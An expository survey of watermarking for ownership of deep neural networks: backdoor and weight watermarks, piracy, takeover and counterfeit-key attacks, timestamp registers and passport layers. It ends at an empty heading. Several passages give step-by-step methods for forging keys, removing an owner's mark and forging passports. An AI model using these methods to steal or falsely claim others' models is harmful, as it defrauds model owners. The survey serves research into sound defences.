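# Piracy-resistant watermarks for deep neural networks

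## What a model watermark proves and how a second one undermines it

A model watermark is a behaviour or weight pattern that the maker of a neural network puts in it to prove ownership later. The idea comes from digital media, where publishers hide identifying signals in images, sound and video. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) applied it to neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, and researchers have since proposed many other methods. They designed most of these to resist a thief who tries to remove the watermark. But a thief can also leave it in place and train a second one into the same network. The thief and the real owner then have equally good proof of ownership, so the owner's watermark does little to establish whose network it is.

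### Training, fine-tuning and licensing

Most of the networks in this literature are image classifiers, which take an image and return one label from a fixed list. They compute the label through layers of arithmetic controlled by adjustable numbers called weights. Before training, the weights are random, so the labels are no better than guesses.

Training a network means running labelled examples through it and adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from the correct ones. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for each example equals −log q, where q is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when q is 0.9 and about 2.3 when q is 0.1. For each batch of examples, the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves it slightly that way. One pass through the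 training data is an epoch, and Uchida and colleagues trained their network for 200 epochs. After training, the developer tests the model on examples kept out of the training data. The share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly is its normal accuracy.

A finished model can still be trained further. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually with less data than the original training used. It takes little compute and lets buyers adapt a model to their own tasks, which is a large part of why they buy one. It is also the root of the piracy problem. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wenger and colleagues, 2019) points out that owners typically add their watermarks by this same kind of incremental training, and anyone else who holds the weights can add their own in the same way.

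Owners want to protect their models because the initial training is expensive. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (Yao, Song and Jin, 2025) puts the cost for GPT-4 at about $40 million. An owner can earn the money back by keeping the model on a server and charging for answers, or by licensing copies, which gives customers the weights. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) describes the risk that customers will share the model beyond the terms of the licence or resell it. A watermark gives the owner evidence to show afterwards, but it does not stop customers from doing this.

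### Marks in the weights and marks in behaviour

Large networks have far more weights than their task requires, so many settings of those weights classify about equally well. This lets the owner embed a watermark by steering training towards a setting that classifies well and also carries a message.

Uchida and colleagues wrote the message directly into the model's weights. They trained a ten-class image model on the loss E(w) = E₀(w) + c·E_R(w), where E₀ is the ordinary classification loss, E_R measures the error in reading the hidden message, and c sets the balance between them. To read the message, a verifier averages the filters of one chosen layer into a list of 576 numbers, w, and multiplies it by a secret matrix X. Bit j of the message is 1 if the sum Σᵢ Xⱼᵢwᵢ is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Embedding 256 bits did not noticeably harm the model's performance. Its test error was 7.97%,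 compared with 8.04% for an unmarked network. The drawback is that the verifier needs access to the weights (white-box access), which a thief running the model on a private server will not provide.

Adi and colleagues put the mark in the model's behaviour instead, using a backdoor, a trained-in rule by which a chosen trigger in the input produces a chosen output. Their triggers are abstract images unrelated to the model's task, each with a randomly assigned label. A ten-class model that never saw them in training would match about one label in ten by chance, while the marked model matches nearly all of them. Other schemes stamp a small pattern onto ordinary images and assign one label to every image that has it. Both kinds of trigger require only black-box access, meaning the owner can send queries and look at the answers, so the owner can test a model on someone else's server.

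The verifier measures watermark accuracy, the share of marked inputs for which the model gives the output the watermark prescribes, and accepts the mark when this score exceeds a verification threshold. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that an innocent model may pass by accident if the threshold is low, while a high threshold lets a thief alter a stolen copy just enough to score below it.

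### A dispute in which both keys verify

Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, call the owner Alice and the attacker Bob. With a behavioural watermark, a piracy dispute between them would run like this:

1. Alice trains a model with a watermark, keeps her key secret and licenses a copy to Bob.
2. Bob makes marked inputs with a key of his own, fine-tunes the copy on them, and sells the result as his work.
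3. Alice recognises the model and goes to a judge. The judge runs her marked inputs through it, and the watermark accuracy clears the threshold.
4. Bob replies that Alice stole the model from him. The judge runs his marked inputs through the same model, and they clear the threshold as well.

Both results are correct. Each is evidence that somebody trained that mark into the model at some point, but neither test shows who did so first, which the judge needs to know. Adelsbach and Sadeghi call this impasse the authorship-deadlock in *Advanced Techniques for Dispute Resolving and Authorship Proofs on Digital Works*. The problem is older than neural network watermarks. *Can invisible watermarks resolve rightful ownerships?* (1997) showed that several people could claim the same watermarked image, and concluded that the watermarking schemes of the time could not settle ownership alone. A dated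 record of the keys can break the tie if the owner lodged one in time.

Yao and colleagues think the deadlock is less serious than it looks. Alice still has a version with only her mark, from before Bob changed the model, but Bob has no version with only his, because all his copies derive from hers. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar test to language models, in which the rightful owner is the party who can produce both the unmarked original and a copy with a single watermark.

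This rule is sensible, but it depends on things outside the watermark. Alice must have kept the earlier copy, and the judge must require one from each side. Her mark must also have survived Bob's training, or Bob will have a model with only his mark. The rule also doesn't help if Bob never trained anything, which is possible.

### What the attacker is after

Li and colleagues distinguish three aims, corruption, piracy and takeover, all of which involve changing the model. Fan and colleagues studied an attack that leaves the weights unchanged and searches for a key that happens to pass verification. They call this an ambiguity attack, and the resulting key is a counterfeit key.

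| Attack | Weights | Owner's key afterwards | Attacker's key afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption: destroy the owner's mark | altered | fails | none |
| Piracy: add a pirate watermark | altered | verifies | verifies |
| Takeover: replace the owner's mark | altered | fails | verifies |
| Counterfeit key: find a key that already passes | untouched | verifies | verifies |

A judge cannot tell piracy from a counterfeit key, but the two call for different defences. A model that stopped working whenever anyone trained a second mark into it would prevent piracy but not a counterfeit key, because counterfeiting requires no training. With the secret matrix of Uchida and colleagues, finding such a key is almost trivial. For each bit, the attacker draws a row of random numbers and, if the row gives the wrong bit, flips the sign of every number in it. The resulting key also verifies on the marked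 version that Alice kept in her archive, so the judge can no longer use that version to decide whose claim is true.

Researchers use the terms for these attacks inconsistently, so a claim of resistance can mean different things. *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (Boenisch, 2020) lists the addition of a new mark under "forging" and also, as a weak form, under "overwriting". Yao and colleagues count an overwriting attack as successful only if the original mark disappears, so by their standard the defence succeeds when both marks verify. Li and colleagues set out to prevent that outcome and would count it as a failure.

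Liu and colleagues add that a dishonest accuser can prepare a key that passes verification on models other people later train independently, and then use it to accuse those innocent developers of theft.

### Three requirements that come apart

Against these attacks Li and colleagues ask three things of a watermark. Authentication is a strongly verifiable link between the mark and its owner. Persistence means that an attacker cannot corrupt, remove or manipulate the mark. Piracy resistance means that an attacker cannot add marks of their own in order to dispute ownership. (Other lists are longer; nearly all include fidelity, the condition that the mark should not noticeably harm normal accuracy.)

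A watermark that is hard to remove does not necessarily prevent someone from adding another. Li and colleagues tested a stamped-pattern scheme on CIFAR-10, a collection of images in ten classes. After they trained a pirate watermark into the model, the owner's watermark still scored 100%, but so did the pirate's, and normal accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 85.6%. The owner's watermark was therefore persistent, at least against this attack, but the scheme had no piracy resistance. It also lacked authentication, because nothing tied the pattern to a particular person, and anyone who discovered it could claim to have put it there.

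Whether a watermark survives depends on how the model is altered. The message that Uchida and colleagues wrote into a model's weights stayed intact after fine-tuning, and even after they deleted 65% of the parameters. But *A survey of Deep Neural Network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) reports that writing another 256 bits with a different matrix left the original message full of errors. *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Heng and colleagues, 2025) notes that licensed customers can unintentionally erode a backdoor watermark by fine-tuning the model. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) tested eleven published schemes against a large set of removal attacks, and none withstood them all.

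A watermark can likewise provide authentication without resisting piracy. Adi and colleagues had the owner make cryptographic commitments to the trigger pictures and labels before embedding them, so that the owner could reveal them later but not change them. They also defined unforgeability: an attacker who sees the owner's public verification key, but not the secret one, must be unable to convince a third party that they own the model. *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) relays the objection that several backdoors in one model would mean several valid watermarks, and that this voids the unforgeability claim. Read strictly, the claim still holds, because the formal definition requires the attacker to pass a check against the owner's verification key, and a pirate can avoid that check by using a new pair of keys. Adi and colleagues were aware of this gap and listed "ownership piracy" separately,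 among properties of practical interest that they left out of their core definition.

### The assumed attacker and the price of piracy

No watermark could resist an attacker with unlimited means, so every claim of resistance rests on assumptions about the attacker. Li and colleagues make typical ones. They assume that the watermarking method is public and only the owner's key is secret, and that the attacker uses the same method to make a rival claim of ownership. They also assume that the attacker has limited training data and computing power and wants a working model, so an attack that ruins normal accuracy has failed.

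In defining what makes a backdoor hard to remove, Adi and colleagues describe two trivial cases that explain the restrictions on means and on accuracy. Anyone can produce a model without the owner's mark if the model doesn't have to be useful. Anyone with enough data and computing power can train a good model from scratch, which won't contain the mark either. Neither case would reveal a flaw in the watermark. Boenisch makes the related point that a person with enough data to train a good model has less reason to steal one.

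There is less agreement on how much data the attacker should have. Li and colleagues gave the attacker 5,000 of the original training images when they tested older schemes. Yao and colleagues let the attacker use the original training data and restrict only computing power. In terms of data, this is a harsher test of a defence. Results under the two assumptions are not directly comparable.

A watermark design can't stop an attacker who holds the weights from training the model further, but it can make the result useless or the training too resource-intensive. Lukas and colleagues call a removal attack effective if it removes the watermark and keeps the model's accuracy high, and efficient if it uses few resources compared with retraining. Piracy attacks should be judged by the same criteria, plus the accuracy of the pirate's watermark.

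An attack can fail because the model never learns the pirate watermark. In *DeepTracer* (2025), the attacker's watermark reached only 11.16% accuracy on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST and 9.79% on CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, and 0.89% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. These rates are close to chance, and no judge would accept them as proof of ownership. Null embedding instead ties a model's accuracy to a pattern computed from the owner's key, with the aim that adding a second watermark destroys normal accuracy.

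An attacker can train longer to recover the lost accuracy, so the measure has to include the computation used for training. The usual yardstick is the computation needed to train a comparable model from scratch, because an attacker who uses more than that has saved nothing by stealing the model. Li and colleagues also state a more commercial goal, that buying a licence should cost less than piracy. The two standards can differ considerably. An attacker who lacks the owner's data may be unable to train a comparable model at all, so a piracy attack could still be worthwhile even if it takes more computing time than the original training.

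## Backdoor watermarks: adding a second mark in ten epochs

The usual reference points for backdoor watermarks are two designs from 2018. One uses abstract pictures as triggers, and the other stamps a pattern on ordinary images. Li and colleagues rebuilt both designs on four tasks, then simulated a thief who had a copy of each model and 5,000 of its training images. They added a second working watermark to all eight models within ten epochs.

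### How the two designs work

Adi and colleagues collected 100 abstract pictures and assigned each a random class, such as "automobile". During training they added two of the pictures to every batch of ordinary images. The finished CIFAR-10 model gave the assigned label for all 100 pictures, while an unmarked model did so for 7%. Accuracy on ordinary images was 93.81%, compared with 93.42% without the mark.

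The owner locks this key with cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. With 100 pictures the procedure is:

1. Alice draws a random string for each picture and each label, and computes a commitment from each item and its string.
2. She publishes the 200 commitments, which reveal nothing about the pictures.
3. In a dispute she gives the judge the pictures, labels and random strings. The judge recomputes the commitments, compares them with the published ones, and checks that the labels are not simply correct descriptions of the pictures.
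4. The judge runs the pictures through the disputed model and accepts the claim if the model returns the committed labels for all but a small, agreed share.

The commitments stop Alice from switching to more convenient pictures after the dispute begins. Bob can still train a mark of his own into his copy and publish commitments to it. When Alice opens her commitments, she also reveals her pictures, and anyone who sees them can train the model to forget them. Adi and colleagues rely on the judge to keep the key confidential, and they sketch a cryptographic proof that would let Alice convince the public without revealing it.

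Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed the other design at IBM in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*. Four of them set out the procedure in a patent, *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021). The owner picks a true class and a false one, say car and aeroplane. They copy some car images from the training data, write "TEST" on the copies and relabel them as aeroplanes. Then they train the model on both the original and altered images. The finished model still classifies ordinary cars correctly but labels a car with "TEST" on it as an aeroplane. The owner can instead add a particular pattern of noise, or use images from an unrelated task, such as a handwritten "1" labelled as an aeroplane.

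Gu and colleagues consider one marked image enough to check a suspicious online service, because an unmarked model that classifies ordinary cars correctly is very unlikely to classify stamped ones as aeroplanes. They also say the mark withstands fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the weights) and model inversion (reconstructing inputs from a model), but they do not discuss a second mark.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Trigger Set-Based Watermarks Embedded in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2021) reviewed the published tests of eleven trigger set-based schemes. The designers of only four, including Adi and colleagues, had tried adding a second mark.

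### Fine-tuning as a tie-breaker

Adi and colleagues argued that a second mark would be weaker than the first, not that it would be impossible to add. They based this on their fine-tuning tests, which compared models trained on the abstract pictures from the start with models that had the pictures added after training was finished. Both kinds scored 100% on the pictures at first. After further training, the marks from the start held up as well or better in every comparison, and the gap was largest when they reset the model's last layer to random values and retrained all the layers. Alice can put her mark in from the start, but Bob has to use the weaker kind because he receives a finished model.

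To test this, they collected 100 new pictures and trained a watermarked model on them for as many epochs as it had trained on the original 100. When they then fine-tuned the model, accuracy on the new pictures dropped sharply, while accuracy on the original ones stayed high and even improved.

If that result held generally, a judge could settle a dispute by fine-tuning the model and seeing which mark fades. But this would only help an owner who had marked the model during training. If Alice had added her mark to a finished model, as many owners do, she would have used the same technique as Bob and would have no advantage. Adi and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. They left piracy out of their core definition because a second mark that is easy to remove would contradict the requirement that watermarks be hard to remove.

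### The re-test

Li and colleagues used four image tasks: handwritten digits (MNIST), faces (YTFaces), traffic signs (GTSRB) and CIFAR-10. They trained the pirate watermark into the face models for one epoch and into the others for ten. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so ten epochs on 5,000 images take about as much computation as one epoch on the full set. Adi and colleagues trained their own CIFAR-10 models for 60 epochs.

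| Task | Owner's design | Normal accuracy, before → after | Owner's mark, after | Pirate watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | abstract pictures | 98.5% → 97.4% | 48.8% | 93.0% |
| Faces | abstract pictures | 98.4% → 95.4% | 53.3% | 98.0% |
| Traffic signs | abstract pictures | 96.0% → 95.7% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | abstract pictures | 84.7% → 84.0% | 98.2% | 98.0% |
| Digits | stamped pattern | 98.6% → 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
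| Faces | stamped pattern | 98.4% → 98.1% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | stamped pattern | 96.1% → 96.0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | stamped pattern | 86.0% → 85.6% | 100% | 100% |

Adding the second mark barely reduces the model's normal accuracy. The largest loss was three percentage points, on faces, and in six of the eight cases it was below one point, so the thief could still sell any of these models.

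In some cases, the attack goes beyond piracy and also damages Alice's mark. Her score on the abstract pictures fell by about half on the digit and face models. With a verification threshold of 50%, she would fail on the digit model while Bob passed easily, so the attack would amount to a takeover. The 83.2% for stamped faces is an average over runs that varied by 34 points, so her mark probably survived most runs and was largely lost in others.

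This first test left out the fine-tuning step that was supposed to expose the pirate, so Li and colleagues ran it again with Adi and colleagues' settings. They trained both watermarks for the same number of epochs, then fine-tuned the model for ten epochs. The pirate's watermark survived better than the owner's on all four tasks, so using fine-tuning to settle ownership would have favored the pirate. On digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, the pirate's watermark kept 82% accuracy on average, while the owner's fell to 57%.

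The two groups got opposite results from what was meant to be the same experiment, and it isn't obvious which result is more typical. Their models differed (on CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues' were about nine points more accurate), and the outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on how aggressive it is. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned with the small learning rate they had reached by the end of training, so each step moved the weights only a little. Lee and colleagues chose harsher settings. When they fine-tuned models with abstract-picture marks for ten epochs, without adding a second mark, the owner's score fell to 60% on CIFAR-10 and 26% on CIFAR-100.

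The disagreement is enough to rule the method out for use in court. Somebody has to choose the learning rate, the data and the number of epochs, and those choices may decide who wins. Bob can also prepare for the test by training his mark longer than Alice trained hers.

### Why there is room for another mark

Li and colleagues say the problem arises because these designs keep the watermark separate from the model's normal classification. The rules the model uses to recognise a car do not depend on the rule about "TEST", so a thief can add another watermark rule without changing how the model recognises cars.

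Suppose Bob wants the model to classify cars with the word "DEMO" on them as ships. He fine-tunes it on ordinary images with their correct labels and on "DEMO" cars labelled "ship". The ordinary images preserve normal accuracy, while the "DEMO" images teach the model the new rule. This rule doesn't contradict anything the model has already learned, because neither ordinary cars nor "TEST" cars have "DEMO" on them. The network has far more weights than its task requires, so it can learn the new rule and still classify ordinary images and "TEST" cars as before.

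Both 2018 designs use this spare room. Adi and colleagues suggest that owners who expect to prove their claim in public several times train several backdoors into the model and reveal a different one each time. Their formal definition of a strong backdoor requires that two randomly drawn trigger sets almost never overlap. Gu and colleagues also allow for several triggers with several labels in one model. Bob needs to add only one mark, and he can use the same room that Alice has for spares, although Adi and colleagues warn that too many backdoors will damage accuracy.

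If a second mark can be added because backdoor watermarks are independent of normal classification, the remedy is to remove that independence. Null embedding attempts this by making the owner's mark a constraint on normal classification from the first epoch of training.

### Removing the first mark before adding the second

Lee and colleagues think an attacker who only adds a mark is wasting effort, because the judge would have ways to resolve the resulting dispute. They tested a more ambitious attack, in which the thief first removes Alice's mark and then adds another.

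The experiments covered 55 marked models, made by applying eleven watermarking schemes to five image collections. The thief had half of the test set but none of the training data. To remove the mark, the thief collected unrelated images, labelled them with the stolen model's answers, and trained a new network on them. This network learned the task from those labels but had little chance to learn the original trigger images, which were not in its training set. The thief then fine-tuned it to recognise a new set of trigger images.

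With abstract pictures on CIFAR-10, the thief's mark ended at 98% and the owner's at 17%. With a stamped pattern, the scores were 100% and 0.28%. Lee and colleagues counted a model as lost only if its normal accuracy had fallen by no more than five points. By that standard, the thief's mark was clearly ahead in 24 of the 55 models, and in 21 of them it led by at least 60 points. The approach works less well on tasks with many classes, such as CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, where copying the model through its answers greatly reduced accuracy.

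These results are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, whose thief had 5,000 of the original training images. Lee and colleagues' thief has none and does more work, including training a whole network. The owner also ends up in a worse position, because the only readable mark in the disputed model is the thief's.

### Comparing copies

A second mark would do no harm if the judge had another way to tell who came first. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judge ask both parties for a working model with no watermark. Alice can hand over the version she had before she added her mark, but Bob has no such version because he stole the model after she marked it. Similarly, judges of disputes over images and video have long been able to ask for the unmarked original.

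Alice may not have an unmarked version either. If she follows Adi and colleagues' advice and trains the mark in from the start, none ever exists. She could train a fresh model without the mark, but she would pay for training twice, and a thief with enough data and money could do the same. This test therefore works worst for the marks that were supposed to last longest. Yao and colleagues' rule suits her better because it requires a copy with only her own mark.

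Both versions of the test have trouble if a thief removes Alice's mark. He then has a working model with no mark, and after adding his own he has one with only his. Lee and colleagues answer that such a thief would have used the stripped model, and no dispute would have arisen. That is true of a thief who wants to avoid notice, but it is less convincing for one who wants to sell licences and needs to look like the owner. Their own combined attack is designed for the thief who wants to sell licences.

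### What a register of dates has to record

The other suggestion is to keep a dated record of who had what. Adi and colleagues say that the owner must publish the commitments, for example on a blockchain (a public ledger whose entries nobody can backdate), before anyone uses them for verification. *DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea in more detail.

DAWN protects a model that stays on the owner's server. The thief there has no copy and trains an imitation on the answers the server gives. DAWN changes the answers to a small share of queries, under 0.5%, and the imitation picks up these deliberate errors as a backdoor. Because each customer sends different queries, each gets a different mark. The defence against piracy lies entirely in the register. The owner publishes a cryptographic hash of the model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file,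 and a hash of each customer's mark. Four rules govern disputes:

- A mark counts only if the owner published it after the hash of the model it belongs to.
- A mark can show that a suspect model is an imitation only if the suspect's hash is later than the owner's, or absent.
- The accused can contest the finding only if they have published a hash of their own model.
- If both sides have registered a model, the earlier one is the original.

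Li and colleagues object that this does not keep a second mark out of the model, and that a thief who registers before the owner wins. The objection is stronger if the register dates only keys, because a backdoor key is just a set of pictures and labels, which Bob can draw up without having any model. He can register his key years before Alice trains her model, then train it into her model when he gets a copy, so that his key verifies and has the earlier date.

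Dating the models as well, as DAWN requires, prevents this. Bob's key passes on his altered copy but fails on the file Alice registered, because he never trained his key into that file. Alice's key passes on both. The judge can now compare these results along with the dates of the two copies.

The date of the key still matters, for a different reason. Szyller and colleagues point out that someone with access to two models can look for inputs on which they disagree and present the second model's answers as a watermark. Their rules require a mark to be later than the accuser's own model, but don't require it to be earlier than the accused model. Bob could register a mediocre model early, wait for Alice's to appear, collect inputs on which the two differ, and register her model's answers as his mark. Under the four rules, her model would count as an imitation. Adi and colleagues' condition that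 a key must be public before verification has the same weakness, since Bob can publish a counterfeit key after studying the model and before going to court. The rules need to establish that he fixed his key before he had access to the disputed model. Adi and colleagues' formal definition does require this, since the attacker must commit to a key before the model exists.

### Registering every possible label

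A dishonest claimant can still try to get around an early deadline by committing to every possible label. Suppose the model has ten classes and Bob has 100 pictures. He does not know how a future model will label them, so he commits to each picture ten times, once with each label. When the model appears, he opens only the 100 commitments that match its labels.

This works if the judge lets the claimant choose which pairs to open. It fails under Adi and colleagues' procedure, where the claimant must open every pair in the key and every miss counts. A key with all thousand pairs would score 10%.

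Bob's next option is to spread the guesses over many separate keys and bring only the lucky one to court. How far he gets depends on the size of the key. Szyller and colleagues calculate the chance that an arbitrary key passes on an unrelated model. For a key with |T| inputs, a model with m classes and a tolerated error rate e, it is

P = Σᵢ C(|T|, i) · ((m−1)/m)ⁱ · (1/m)^(|T|−i), summed from i = 0 to e·|T|.

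Each term is the probability of exactly i misses when each input has a 1/m chance of matching. If one query is enough to prove ownership of a ten-class model, Bob needs ten keys to be certain of success. If the judge requires five matches out of ten inputs, P is about 1 in 600, and 600 registrations give Bob a better than even chance. If the judge requires 50 matches out of 100, Bob would need more than 10²³ registrations, which is infeasible.

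DAWN already has to handle large numbers of keys because it registers one for each customer. The judge multiplies P by the number of marks registered for the model. To keep the chance of a false match below 2⁻⁶⁴ with a million registered marks, P has to be below 5.4 × 10⁻²⁶. At a tolerated error rate of 50%, that takes 109 inputs for a model with ten classes and 27 for one with 256. Those are modest numbers of inputs, but the count of marks has to include everything the claimant registered. Szyller and colleagues count the marks attached to one model, and Bob could attach his to many models or register under many names.

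The formula also assumes that a model's answers to unfamiliar inputs are unpredictable and spread evenly over the classes. The false accusations that Liu and colleagues describe violate this assumption, because the accuser prepares inputs that independently trained models will tend to label the same way. A long key therefore protects much less against such an accuser than the formula suggests.

If Bob has the weights, he has little reason to register thousands of guesses, because he can choose one key and train it into the model. Mass registration is more useful to someone who wants to claim a model he cannot alter, such as one on another company's server.

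### When dates decide the matter

Dates can settle a piracy dispute if Alice registered both her key and a hash of the marked model before anyone else had the file. She must also have kept that exact file, because any change to the weights changes the hash. Each new version of the model therefore needs a new entry. The court also has to accept the register, which depends on law and custom rather than on the watermark's design. If Alice never registered the model, or an insider copied it before she did, Bob can register the stolen file first. The dates will then support his claim, because the register shows only who published a hash first, and that person may not have trained the model.

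Even with a perfect record, Alice must link the registered model to the disputed one, and with a backdoor watermark she relies on her mark to do that. A damaged mark may be enough. After Li and colleagues' attack, the digit model still matched 48.8% of the owner's labels. If answers are evenly spread, an unmarked ten-class model would match 49 of 100 labels less than once in 10²² tries. A judge who knows that Alice fixed her key in advance could reasonably accept that result, although it would fail a 50% threshold. The 17% that remained on CIFAR-10 after Lee and colleagues' attack is much weaker evidence, because an unmarked model would do that well about one time in fifty. Alice could then prove that she had a model first but would have very little evidence that Bob's came from it.

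## Passports and counterfeit keys: claiming a model without retraining it

A counterfeit key passes verification on an unchanged model, so a defence that only stops Bob from retraining the model does not prevent this forgery. Fan and colleagues measured how easily he can make such a key and designed a defence against it.

### Fitting a key to a finished model

Ordinary training holds the inputs fixed and changes the weights, while counterfeiting does the reverse. Fan and colleagues tried it on a CIFAR-10 model that carried Adi and colleagues' abstract-picture mark:

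1. Bob picks some pictures at random and gives each a random label.
2. He adds noise to each picture, scaled down by a factor of 0.04 so that it is invisible.
3. He runs the pictures through the model and computes the cross-entropy loss against his labels.
4. He adjusts the noise to lower the loss, and repeats.

After about 100 epochs, the model gave Bob's label for every picture. This took 100 seconds, about 5% of the original training time, and Bob needed none of the training data. These pictures are adversarial examples, meaning that a small calculated change to each one alters the model's answer.

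The mark that Uchida and colleagues wrote into the weights was even faster to counterfeit. Bob chooses his own 256 bits and adjusts the secret matrix X until the weights yield them. This took 50 seconds, or 2.5% of the training time, and the numbers in his matrix looked much like those in a genuine one.

Fine-tuning did not expose the counterfeit watermarks either. After Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the model watermarked with pictures for CIFAR-100, it matched 25.0% of the owner's labels and 27.8% of the counterfeit ones. The owner's and the counterfeit watermarks in the weights both still scored 100%.

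Other kinds of watermark have the same weakness. *SSL-WM* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on a watermark for image encoders, networks that other developers build classifiers on. The watermark uses a secret patch that makes those classifiers give a wrong label. Lv and colleagues computed their own patch from the encoder, and it reached an average watermark accuracy of 92.32%.

*MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) studies spiking networks, whose units fire when an internal charge crosses a threshold. Its key lists certain units and whether each should be above or below its threshold when the model receives a secret input. None of 30,000 random keys passed on any of the paper's models. But the paper also found that someone who can inspect a model can make a key that passes by choosing units that already have the right values. Testing random keys therefore measures only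 how often keys match by accident.

Some language-model fingerprints let Bob claim a model with almost no computation. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a scheme in which the owner asks fixed questions and treats one answer to each as a 0 and another as a 1. If Bob is allowed to decide which is which after seeing the answers, he can read any message he likes out of any model, and error correction doesn't prevent this because his message contains no errors.

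### Proposition 1 and its assumptions

Fan and colleagues argue that the weakness arises because the model's accuracy does not depend on the key. They prove in their Proposition 1 that an attacker can always construct a counterfeit under this condition. In the proof, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and searches for a key that minimises the verification error. The model's normal accuracy stays the same because its weights have not changed.

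The second step assumes that the search succeeds, which is plausible when the claimant may choose every pixel of a picture or every number in a matrix, since these far outnumber the labels or bits to match. But if the rules require the matrix to be the output of a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, Bob could only try different inputs to the hash. With 256 bits to match, each attempt would succeed with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, even though accuracy would still not depend on the key. So "always" is too strong. The two possible remedies are to make accuracy depend on the key, as Fan and colleagues chose to do, or to restrict which keys count.

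### Passport layers

Many image networks contain normalisation layers. These bring the numbers in each channel (one of the feature maps a layer produces) to a standard range, multiply them by a scale γ and add a shift β. Normally γ and β are stored with the other weights. In a passport layer, the network computes them from secret inputs, P_γ and P_β, which together form the passport:

O = γ·(W ∗ X) + β, with γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ) and β = Avg(W ∗ P_β).

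Here X is the layer's ordinary input, W is its set of filters, ∗ is convolution, and Avg averages the result over each channel. The same filters process both the image and the passport. During training, the weights adapt to the scales and shifts that the owner's passport produces. A different passport produces different scales and shifts, so each passport layer passes the wrong values to the next layer.

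The owner can also write a message in the signs of the scales. To do so, the owner adds the term Σᵢ max(γ₀ − γᵢbᵢ, 0) to the training loss, where γᵢ is the i-th scale, bᵢ is its prescribed sign (+1 or −1), and γ₀ is 0.1. The term is zero only when every scale has the prescribed sign and a magnitude of at least 0.1. A layer with 256 channels holds 256 bits, or 32 characters of text.

Fan and colleagues tested attacks on two network designs, AlexNet and ResNet-18. One attacker used random passports. Another had all the original training data and tried to find scales and shifts that would restore the model's accuracy.

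| Model | No passport layers | Correct passport | Random passport | Forged passport, at best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.1% | 90.9% | about 10% | 84% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 94.6% | about 10% | 70% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 68.3% | 68.3% | about 1% | 40–44% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.3% | 75.5% | about 1% | 35–38% |

(They give two slightly different figures for each forgery on CIFAR-100.)

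With a random passport, the model's accuracy is no better than guessing. With a forged one, accuracy is much higher, so the judge needs a rule for how large a loss of accuracy disproves a claim. Fan and colleagues set the limit at 3 percentage points for AlexNet and 20 for ResNet-18 after seeing these results. Both limits are just below the losses in their own forgery attacks on CIFAR-10.

The owner can distribute the passport with the model, but this makes each prediction about 10% slower and requires every customer to keep the passport secret. Alternatively, the owner can train the network to work with both ordinary normalisation layers and passport layers, and release only the ordinary version. Customers notice no difference, but training takes at least twice as long, and the judge needs access to the weights to insert the passport layers. A third version adds trigger pictures so that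 the owner can first check a suspect model through queries.

Under their Proposition 2, which is close to a definition, a scheme is safe from counterfeiting if accuracy depends on the key and every forged key lowers accuracy by more than the limit. Whether passports meet the second condition is an empirical question, and the table covers only the forgeries that Fan and colleagues tried.

### How attackers forged working passports

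Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, found a better forgery. The obstacle had been that scales rarely change sign during training, so an attacker who adjusts them directly gets stuck. Chen and colleagues gave them a way round:

1. Bob takes the model without its passport. The missing scales and shifts show him where the passport layers were.
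2. He inserts ordinary normalisation layers there, with every scale at 1 and every shift at 0.
3. In each one he adds a small two-layer network that takes all the layer's scales together and outputs corrected ones.
4. He trains the scales, the shifts and these small networks on ordinary labelled images, and leaves the original filters alone.

With 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, a counterfeit passport reached 88.2% accuracy on an AlexNet with five passport layers, compared with 88.9% for the genuine passport. On a ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers, the counterfeit reached 92.1%, compared with 94.8%. Both losses are within Fan and colleagues' limits. On the ResNet, 47% of the counterfeit's signs differed from the owner's, about as many as would differ between two unrelated messages.

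The small networks matter most when Bob has little data. With 1,000 images, they brought an AlexNet that normally scored 90.2% back to 84.2%, while adjusting the scales directly reached only 64.8%. Bob doesn't need the owner's images either. In another test, he came within a percentage point of the original 93.1% with 10,000 images the owner had never used.

Chen and colleagues summarise the accuracy loss as less than 2%, which understates it for harder tasks. On the 256-class Caltech-256 dataset, the accuracy of a ResNet-18 with ten passport layers fell from 55.4% to 47.9%.

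This attack leaves Bob with whatever signs the training happens to produce, and those signs are unlikely to encode his name. Cui, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Steganographic Passport*, repeated the attack but also required the scales to match a forged signature, and they defeated Fan and colleagues' design on every network and dataset they tried. They also point out that Bob can work back from the scales to a passport image, because every step of the calculation is differentiable.

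### What a one-way hash adds

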